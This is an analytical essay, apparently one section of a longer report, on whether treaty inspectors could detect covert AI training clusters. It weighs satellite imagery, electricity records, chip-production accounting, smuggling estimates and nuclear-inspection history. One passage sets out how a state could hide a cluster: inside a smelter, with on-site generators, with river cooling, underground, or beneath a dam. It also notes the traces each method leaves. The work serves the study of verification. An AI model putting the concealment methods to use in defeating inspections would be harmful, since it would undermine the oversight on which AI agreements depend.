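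Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW site use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and mid-sized offices use the same ones. A 100 kW cluster fits in a 12-metre container, and the outdoor part of its cooling looks like the packaged air-conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

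Aircraft and drones get closer and can look from the side, which helps somewhat at 1 MW, but they still show only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace to them. Koopmanschap and Barten's rating for electricity records at 1,000 H100-equivalents looks too high, since they also write that the size of the load does not distinguish a site of that scale from a hospital or a cold store. A small site also leaves less of a paper trail, because it employs fewer people and attracts less notice.

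In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It provides the direct evidence that satellites can detect sites down to 10 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

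Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is just the round number above the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of larger sites in the sample. If there were 30, the classifier could have found all of them and still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%.

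Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. They think the analysis is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but more effort might reveal smaller ones.

The figure could also be too optimistic. A single tower at Google's Omaha building can remove 30 MW, so a 10 MW site might need only one modest tower, and an owner at the bottom of the economic range could easily choose air-cooled chillers for ordinary reasons such as cost or water supply. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, though they must use more than 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' guide starts at 50 to 100 MW because smaller sites are harder to recognise, and Epoch AI's list of what it misses starts at about the same size. A classifier's success rate measures how often it recognises a data centre in an image that contains one.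 People scanning unfamiliar territory, with no reason to stop at one building rather than the next, will do worse.

The argument from cooling equipment is stronger than the evidence from the classifier. A 100 MW site needs a lot of cooling equipment, which its owner will normally put outdoors, while a 100 kW site can use the kind of units found on any high street. Somewhere between those sizes, the outside of the building no longer shows what it is used for. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is probably too small to identify this way, yet it could pass the limit in MIRI's draft agreement in 12 days. Whether a cluster that small could also train a dangerous model depends on how fast the compute needed is falling.

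### False alarms

Even after analysts recognise a building as a data centre, they still have to tell covert AI clusters from innocent facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, two researchers on AI computing, that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Suppose a test flagged every covert AI cluster and wrongly flagged only 1% of other data centres, which would be remarkably good for a judgement made from outside. Applied to 30,000 data centres, it would flag about 300 innocent ones. If five of the 30,000 were covert clusters, fewer than one in sixty of the flagged buildings would be a real violation.

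Even 30,000 is too low for a small cluster, which could be in a building that nobody lists as a data centre. The United States has roughly six million commercial buildings, and the same test would flag 60,000 of them.

False alarms are much less of a problem for large sites. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, although they think this is probably an undercount because it omits some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use. At the upper figure, a 1% error rate would produce about 13 false alarms. An intelligence service could study 13 buildings one by one, and continue as new ones appeared.

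Combining methods helps if their mistakes are independent. A second test that was also wrong 1% of the time would then cut the 300 false alarms to 3. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent in this way, and for some buildings they are. A warehouse with unusual fans, for example, may have a normal electricity bill. But a bitcoin mine has both the cooling plant and the flat electricity demand, for the same reason that an AI cluster does, so both tests would wrongly flag it. Well over 3 false alarms would therefore remain, most likely at the buildings that most resemble an AI cluster.

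Someone would then have to look inside the buildings. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and infrared images to be most helpful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. A treaty body with access could probably visit 300 buildings within a year, but a holdout state would not let inspectors in. A government considering force could not responsibly bomb 300 buildings to destroy five, so it would first need an informant, an intercepted message or a record of where chips had gone to identify its targets.

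## Whether chip records reveal what is missing

Chip records offer another way to look for a hidden cluster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement should mainly track AI chips from the factory onwards, because searching for the buildings that house them is less reliable. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 MW, less than any site that satellites have reliably identified. They also report that more than 80% of data-centre electricity was then used for work other than AI. Inspectors who demanded entry to every large data centre would therefore spend most of their time in places without AI chips, some of which run classified government networks.

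Scher and Thiergart's remaining argument is that only a small number of factories make the chips. Someone who counts the chips leaving those factories and the chips in declared sites knows roughly how many are unaccounted for, without searching for any buildings. A hidden site with 1,000 chips leaves 1,000 unaccounted for in the register, even if the building looks ordinary from above. They would still watch for new data centres as a second line of defence.

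### From the lithography machine to the customer

Few firms can do any one of the steps that turn silicon into a working AI chip:

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML makes all of these machines |
| Fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into processors | TSMC, for about 90% of the most advanced chips |
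| Memory | Factories make stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | A further plant joins processor and memory into one unit | Mostly TSMC, with a process called CoWoS |
| Design and sale | A company designs the chip, orders it from the factories, and sells it or keeps it | Chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei |

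Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors track every chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and would close any factory where inspectors could not do this. Closure is a crude fallback, but it could stop new supply even if the tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible at present. If simpler chips one day became good enough, a secret factory might be possible, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

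Each stage of chip production also provides a check on the others. Every finished chip needs memory from one company and packaging from another, so a manufacturer that under-reported its output would have to explain where the extra memory went.

After packaging, the number of firms involved grows quickly. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, which sell to cloud companies, and it records the revenue when the server manufacturer takes delivery. There are dozens of smaller cloud companies, many of them new. The large smuggling cases known so far all involve chips that were diverted at this end of the supply chain. The factories' records could therefore give a good estimate of total production but much poorer information about who has the chips now.

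### Production minus known holdings

Under an agreement, the calculation would be:

largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips counted in declared sites − chips known to have been destroyed

Nobody has done this chip by chip. Epoch AI has made the best public approximation, in a database that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes. It estimates production mainly from chip companies' revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures and analysts' reports. For the end of 2025 the result was:

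| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| *Subtotal for these seven companies* | *15.7* |
| Chinese customers, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| **World total** | **20.2** |

The figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from this database are in H100-equivalents, although the two writers call them chips. The companies' holdings add up to 15.7 million only in that unit. The difference matters because an inspector counts physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's 850,000 H100-equivalents were about 520,000 physical chips, so a missing crate of the newest chips is a bigger loss of computing power than a missing crate of H100s.

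Someone who knew only the holdings of the seven companies could conclude that no covert site had more than 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about four times the capacity of Colossus 2, so the bound rules out almost none of the sites that people worry about. The bound is loose because many ordinary owners hold chips included in the 4.5 million. Tesla had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, for example, and smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in the "everyone else" category. An agreement would require these owners to register, and each registration would lower the bound.

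Chip records would have to become much more complete. If inspectors had verified 95% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, the unverified 5% would still have been about a million H100-equivalents. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000, they would have needed to account for 99.5%.

Public estimates are much less precise than that. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft using analysts' estimates of revenue, and nobody has traced the chips to Microsoft's buildings. An error of one percentage point in the seven companies' combined share would move about 200,000 H100-equivalents into or out of the unexplained remainder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its production estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and omits some smaller chip designers. The totals also exclude unsold stock, and Nvidia's inventory was worth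 $21 billion at the end of 2025. Inspectors with access to order books and serial numbers would get far more precise figures, but they would still have to reconcile records from many companies to within a fraction of a per cent.

The stock of AI chips is also growing fast. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Liang's figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply a slightly higher total, about 44 million in July. Ruling out a hidden cluster of 100,000 would mean accounting for 99.75% of 40 million, and this initial count gets harder each year an agreement is delayed.

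Estimates of China's share of AI compute depend on the method. The table lists 1.12 million H100-equivalents for China, or 5.5% of the total. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up, and put about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 in China, including chips made there. Smuggling may explain much of the difference. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million raises China's share at the end of 2025 to nearly 9%.

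### What smuggling shows about the records

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese buyers have still obtained them. This is the closest thing to a real test of chip controls, though there was no global register of chips and there were few inspectors to enforce the controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of chips smuggled to China in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say had left the legal trade by the end of 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discount this figure because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then scale it up, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, most likely about a quarter. The second method multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese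 black market (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year. Combining the two gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its central figure of 660,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and Epoch AI modelled its black-market calculation on theirs.

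American prosecutors have charged employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent many of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a larger training cluster than any known to exist in mid-2024. Such cases make it hard to believe Nvidia's longtime claim, noted in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, that it saw no sign of large-scale diversion.

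Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small-scale example of the accounting that an agreement would need. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing the records with the count revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where those chips were. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership through a network of companies and found possible links to China, but did not locate the missing chips.

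Trade statistics can also expose a gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the same price per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro case, that would be around 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of these chips may also appear in other cases.

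Searches for individual chips have found far fewer. C4ADS found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data. At the price those buyers paid, the purchases and shipments together come to around 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and if Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, they cover less than 1% of it.

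Much of this evidence is public because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Dealers advertise them and talk to reporters, universities mention them in published contracts, and Chinese customs officers record them. A government that was hiding chips from a treaty body would stop all of that. But smugglers have so far evaded export rules that nobody enforced very thoroughly, and would find it harder to get past inspectors who checked serial numbers at every sale. We can't tell from the smuggling record whether the added secrecy would outweigh the stricter inspections.

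Evidence of missing chips can also come too late. The Supermicro indictment describes servers reaching China in April and May 2025, but prosecutors made the charges public only in 2026. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch told a congressional committee that criminal prosecution is slow and demands a high standard of proof, and he recommended using civil penalties more. Evidence that arrives a year after the chips disappeared could help block the next shipment, but by then a 100-day training run would be over.

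### Chips that China makes itself

Export controls and sellers' records cover chips that China buys abroad, but not chips made in Chinese factories. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, at least on paper.

China's output of AI chips is small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that one Chinese company would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, and puts the combined capacity of those chips at less than 1% of what the company's American competitors produce.

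These percentages are less reassuring for an agreement than for the question of who will win a race, because the size of a covert project depends on how many chips it has and hardly at all on how many the rest of the world has. If the world adds 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia supplies half of them, 4% of Nvidia's output that year would be 600,000, enough for six clusters of 100,000.

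Foreign records would still capture part of this supply. Huawei has depended on foreign memory, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced processors for Chinese companies' AI work, in some cases in breach of American rules. TSMC should know how many it made, even if it did not always know who they were for. But Huawei also stockpiled processors and memory before the restrictions took effect, and outside analysts would have to guess how much was left. If China joined an agreement, inspectors in its chip factories could remove most of this uncertainty for future production. If it stayed out, other states would have to estimate its output from equipment sales, memory imports and espionage, and their estimates could easily be off by more than the number of chips in a large training cluster.

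### How much China could divert before a deal

The 2025 smuggling figures cover traders seeking profit, but an agreement would have to account for a government that anticipated it and took chips out of circulation before the first count. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed forecasts, has tried to estimate how many chips such a government could remove. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

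The forecasters estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute hidden at the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. They assume that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal, and that China is competent at concealing the diversion and the United States at carrying out the verification policies in the scenario.

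Such a large number of chips is a small share of the total because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, far more than exist today. Of that total, 0.1% is 200,000 and 1.4% is 2.8 million. The median is comparable to the entire capacity of a leading laboratory at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was then using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The forecasters are less worried than that comparison suggests, because they expect a project with under 1% of the world's compute to progress slowly.

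The estimate is a considered judgement, and the team says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. In a branch of the scenario with a covert Chinese project, the team gave the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median estimate.

Past smuggling suggests that the AI Futures range may be too low. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's stock into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of that range, without a state running the operation. However, the smuggling was hardly secret, and the forecast covers only what China could take without being clearly caught. It also assumes that the United States will enforce the rules much better than it has so far. If enforcement stayed at the level of 2024 and 2025, several per cent would be easier to defend than 1%.

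The forecast assumes China has a year to prepare, so it could be too high for a surprise deal with a quick count, which would leave less time. MIRI's draft gives members 120 days to register their clusters, but negotiations would probably have warned everyone long before that period began.

### How long hidden chips last

A project that lost access to new chips would have to rely on those it already had. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years, but cautions elsewhere that the exact figure is controversial. If a state hid 500,000 chips and they failed at a steady rate between the end of the third year and the end of the sixth, it would have all of them for three years, 250,000 after four and a half, and none after six.

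Chip wear limits a covert project less than it appears to. Companies often retire chips because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, but a covert project that couldn't buy newer ones would keep the old ones running. It could also set some aside as spares, or repair servers with parts from broken ones. Wear matters only to a project that needs years, so a state that intended to do one 100-day training run could finish before wear made any difference.

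Chips could also go missing when their legitimate owners retire them. Data centres around the world hold millions of H100s and similar chips, and will sell or scrap many of them as they install better ones. Tom's Hardware called these a plausible future source for smugglers, though it had seen no evidence that anyone had tried this. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of old chips as carefully as the delivery of new ones. Otherwise a state could report a working chip as scrap and permanently remove it from the count.

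### From a number to an address

Ownership records cover much more of the world's computing power than location records do. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI could assign 78% of that computing power to seven named companies, while its catalogue of sites accounted for only about 15%.

Scher and Thiergart describe a system that would locate a chip by having servers around the world send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The reply carries a digital signature made with a secret key stored on the chip, which proves that the right chip sent it.

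The secret key is the weak point, because a state that extracted it could put it in another device at the approved site, which would respond in the chip's place after the chip had been removed. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on such a system. The system would also need new chips with the feature built in, or an extra processor attached to each old one, so it would not help find chips that disappeared before an agreement began.

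Even a perfect chip register would not lead inspectors to a covert site. Someone hiding a chip could disconnect it from the network, and it would stop replying to the servers. Inspectors would then know which chip was missing, roughly when it disappeared, and where it had last replied. From that they could work out whom to question and which shipments to trace. But the chip could be a thousand kilometres away by the next day, and the register would not show where it went.

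## Whether a determined state could hide a site

A state that has kept chips out of the count must still run them somewhere, and it may put a lot of effort into disguising the site. Koopmanschap and Barten rate the usual detection methods a second time, assuming that the owner does this. Satellites, aircraft and electricity records then all fail to detect a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents and only partly work at 100,000. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites in this range with full confidence, although they think a site at the top of it would be difficult to conceal.

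These ratings are judgements, not the results of a trial in which one team hid a cluster and another looked for it. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves call active concealment under-investigated. They expect better records to account for most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the best-known companies, which would leave roughly a million as a ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. This ceiling reflects only the supply of chips, and a state might be unable to hide anywhere near that many in one place.

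A state can move a site's heat elsewhere and disguise its power supply, but it physically cannot eliminate either, and most ways of making one sign of the site harder to detect make another easier to detect.

### What each kind of concealment leaves behind

The simplest disguise is a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW day and night. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 180 to 210 MW, so a state could shut down a quarter of the smelter and put the chips there. The substation would look the same and the electricity bill would hardly change. But the plant would produce a quarter less metal and take in a quarter less ore, which someone counting trains or ships might notice. It would also need cooling equipment that smelters don't normally have. A chemical works or a chip factory would be better cover, because large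 cooling plants are normal there.

Generating power on site avoids transmission lines and utility records, but the site gives off more heat. Generators that are 40% efficient burn 450 MW worth of fuel to produce 180 MW of electricity, and all 450 MW ends up as heat, some of it in exhaust gas at several hundred degrees. If the fuel were diesel, the site would need about 900 tonnes a day, or 30 large tanker lorries. Gas delivered by pipeline would be less conspicuous, but laying the pipe could be noticed, and the turbines could be traced because only a few companies make large ones. A nuclear reactor would avoid the fuel deliveries but would also attract nuclear inspectors.

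A site that releases its heat into water needs no cooling towers or chillers, which are the best clue from above. Once mixed in, 180 MW of heat would warm a river flowing at 1,000 cubic metres a second by only 0.04 °C, but it would warm a small river flowing at 20 cubic metres a second by about 2 °C, enough to show up in a sharp thermal image. The site would also need large pumps and pipes, because it would have to take in nearly nine cubic metres of water every second to keep the discharge within 5 °C of the river's temperature. The best place for it might be next to a power station that already has such pumps and pipes. A 1,000 MW nuclear station discharges roughly 2,000 MW of heat, and the cluster would add only 9% to that.

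Burying a site hides its halls but makes it much more conspicuous during construction. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site for 100,000 would need 20,000 square metres of floor. If the halls were six metres high, building them would mean removing 120,000 cubic metres of rock, not counting access tunnels or space for cooling plant. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space, so this comes to some 12,000 lorry loads, or 33 a day for a year. That is a lot of traffic for a remote mountain. But digging 1.3 kilometres of two-lane road tunnel produces about as much rock, so a country that is always building roads, railways and mines could easily hide the excavation among its other projects.

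The rock around a buried site could not absorb enough of its heat. Over a 100-day training run, a 180 MW site would release enough heat to warm 35 million cubic metres of granite by 20 °C. Heat travels only about three metres into granite in that time, so the floor and ceiling of the halls could heat only around 120,000 cubic metres, 300 times too little. The owner would still need water pipes or ventilation shafts to remove the heat, as well as a power cable and an entrance. Orders for pumps, transformers and switchgear would also leave a trail, unless the state could buy them under another project's name.

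A state may be able to hide what a site is for even when outsiders can see it being built. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* discusses a military complex in south-west Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Outsiders found the complex and published pictures of it, but they cannot see what will go underneath. A command centre would explain the guards, the secrecy and the tunnels, so it could also be cover for an AI site, though the article offers no evidence that it is.

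### A project beneath a dam

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has a branch in which a covert Chinese project keeps 500,000 H100-equivalents beneath a hydroelectric dam. A dam would solve several of the problems above at once. It generates electricity on site, has cold water flowing past, and gives the state a reason to pour concrete and dig tunnels. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, such a project would need about 500 MW, just over 2% of the capacity of China's Three Gorges Dam. The heat would warm the Yangtze there by less than a hundredth of a degree on average. Someone who knew the height of the reservoir and the flow through the turbines could estimate how much electricity the dam should deliver, but probably not to within 2%.

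The forecasters expect a covert project to have trouble staying secret, but much of their argument is that it would be slow. In a reply to a reader's comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the team said that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to get help from the best legal AI systems, because inspectors would monitor how people used them. The team estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project would produce AI as good as the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The other 90% includes projects that stay hidden but don't succeed in time, so it is not the chance of detection.

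Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team estimates a state using the 1.5% of chips inspectors failed to trace would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, argued that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

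This reasoning depends on the open projects continuing. In *AI 2040*, the legal laboratories keep advancing under supervision, so a hidden cluster falls further behind them. Under a complete shutdown, they would stop advancing and the hidden cluster could catch up. An AI Futures Project author acknowledged this when a reader proposed dismantling the chip industry. The author wrote that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little strategic advantage in *AI 2040*, but might give its owner an advantage after a long shutdown, when years of improved methods had brought the project close to automating AI research. MIRI's draft is much closer to the long-shutdown case.

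The reader was less worried, putting the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70% and expecting governments that had already destroyed their own chip-making machines to bomb it. The reader added that a state that did build a superintelligence would have to use it to build robots and factories, which would stand out in a world without any. The 70% is a guess, and the last point would not reassure anyone who thinks the superintelligence itself is the danger.

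Other readers doubted the assumption that a small project must be slow. One asked how the model allowed for a rush to build an AI that worked more like a brain. The reply was that sudden, large reductions in the computing power AI needs have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is fair as a base rate, but it assumes the coming decade of AI research will resemble past ones. Another reader thought the American and Chinese governments could probably build secret projects with more compute and better knowledge than any outsider, which makes them the hardest states to stop.

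### How outsiders found secret nuclear sites

Nobody has yet searched for a covert AI site, so the best evidence about such a search comes from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty has no known major failure. But an earlier system, which concentrated on the sites that states declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

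Four of the best-known secret sites came to light as follows:

| Site | Work began | Outsiders learned its purpose | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment plants | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | A defector, then inspectors |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | 2002, publicly | An exile group, then satellite images |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006, with earlier digging | By 2009 | Satellite images and secret intelligence |
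| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Early 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |

Iraq is the worst of these failures. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main nuclear centre, but saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. When the air war began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. In mid-1991 an Iraqi engineer defected and described a large programme to enrich uranium with calutrons, which use huge electromagnets. That June an inspection team led by David Kay photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

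Calutrons need a lot of electricity, which makes Iraq's plant at Tarmiya the closest precedent for a hidden data centre. Kay later described how Iraq powered the plant through buried cables from a distant substation of about 150 MW, roughly what the computing equipment in a data centre with 100,000 H100s would draw. The plant stood inside an existing military zone, so it needed no fence of its own. Few of its calutrons were working when the war began, and nobody knows whether it would have stayed hidden at full power. Still, Iraq built the electrical supply for a site of that size without outsiders realising what it was for.

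Natanz came to public attention much sooner. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant there. The group thought it was for making reactor fuel. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, then found the site in commercial satellite images, noticed that its main halls were underground, and concluded in December that it was probably for enriching uranium. American intelligence agencies reportedly knew about it already. Large-scale enrichment did not begin until 2007, so the discovery left years to respond.

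Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, is the best example of detecting underground construction. According to Leon Panetta, CIA director in 2009, the agency first noticed unusual activity there in 2006. The arrival of an anti-aircraft battery also suggested that the tunnels were important. The United States, Britain and France gathered more evidence in secret and announced the discovery in September 2009, a few days after Iran had admitted to the IAEA that it was building a new plant. Enrichment there began in late 2011. Digging into the mountain had drawn attention to the site, but about three years passed between the first suspicions and the public accusation.

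Syria hid a nuclear reactor inside a plain, square building at Al Kibar, in the desert, and ran the cooling water to and from the Euphrates through underground pipes. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by 2006 and thought it odd, but they could not tell from the images what it was. In March 2007, according to the journalist David Makovsky, Israeli agents copied photographs of the interior from the computer of a senior Syrian official visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, about six years after work on it began. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor.

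### Sensors, people and false leads

Satellites were good at detecting construction in these cases but worse than people at identifying what was being built. As far as the public record shows, no satellite image alone both located one of the four sites and established its purpose. This suggests that AI sites would be hard to find, because their purpose is even harder to tell from outside.

Intercepted purchases have also helped expose secret weapons programmes. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya was already talking to Britain and the United States about its weapons programmes, and gave them up two months later. An AI project could be discovered in the same way while it was buying chips, but this would be much less likely once it had them.

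The list of known cases also leaves out any site that nobody has found. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. It had installed them in an existing building after expelling inspectors in 2009. If North Korea had not invited him in, the hall might have stayed secret for longer, and the known cases would have made detection look more reliable than it was.

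Secret intelligence produced the most serious false alarm. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy and other governments had intercepted in Jordan. Most of the agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, but Department of Energy specialists correctly thought they were for rockets. Forged documents supported reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, and a defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November and reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

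The kinds of sources that exposed Iraq's weapons programs in 1991 misled people about them in 2003. Defectors and exile groups often want a foreign government to act, and analysts still have to interpret an intercepted shipment. The inspectors who assessed Iraq correctly in 2003 had been inside the buildings, and a holdout state would not allow that access.

Human sources may nevertheless become more important. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that they will, because AI will flood analysts with noise and disinformation even as it makes technical collection cheap. It also suggests that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their agents, which would make those agents harder to run.

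The risk that an insider will reveal a secret site rises with the number of people who know about it. Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in any given year, independently of the rest. With 1,000 insiders, the chance that at least one talks that year is 63%. With 100, it is just under 10%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and real insiders don't act independently, since they watch each other and share the same fears, but a large group is still much more likely to leak than a small one. A project that left most of its research to AI agents could keep the number of insiders small. Construction workers would know about the tunnels but wouldn't need to know their purpose.

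Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which five include protection for whistleblowers and four include human intelligence or interviews. They expect such programmes to help most when owners hide their sites from sensors. But legal protection in a member state does little for an engineer in a holdout state, who would also need a way to get himself and his family out. The Iraqi calutron engineer, for example, reached the Americans only after Iraq had lost a war.

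### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear work leaves physical traces that AI training does not. In 2008 inspectors found particles of processed uranium in the soil at Al Kibar, even though Israel had bombed the reactor and Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. AI chips emit no radiation and leave no similar residue, so if an owner moved them out the day before an inspection, the inspectors would find empty racks and a large cooling system.

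Thousands of legitimate data centres also look much like a covert training site. A government that finds an undeclared enrichment plant has usually found a violation, because few countries have reason to build one and those that do are expected to declare it. An undeclared hall of servers may be a bitcoin mine, and even one full of AI chips could be running a chatbot rather than training a model.

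AI programmes also leave outsiders less time to act. Iran needed almost five years after the exile group's announcement to begin large-scale enrichment at Natanz, and then had to build up a stock of uranium. A training run might finish 100 days after the owner installed the last server. If outsiders took three years to become sure about an AI site, as they did with Fordow, they would have to notice it at the start of a long construction project to act in time.

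A covert AI training site would be easier to find than a covert enrichment plant in one respect, because it would use far more electricity. Modern centrifuges use so little that a plant of 3,000, the number Iran planned for Fordow, could probably run on about a megawatt. A site with 100,000 H100s would need around 200 times as much and would have to get rid of the heat. Baker is fairly optimistic about AI treaties on other grounds, arguing that with enough preparation the main problems of verification would be no harder than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. But this argument is about states that have agreed to inspections of their chips, so it is much less reassuring about a state that keeps inspectors out.

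### Combining weak clues

No single clue is likely to identify a hidden AI site, but several together might. Analysts can combine them using Bayes' rule, starting with the odds that a site is covert and multiplying by how much more likely each clue would be at a covert site than at an innocent one.

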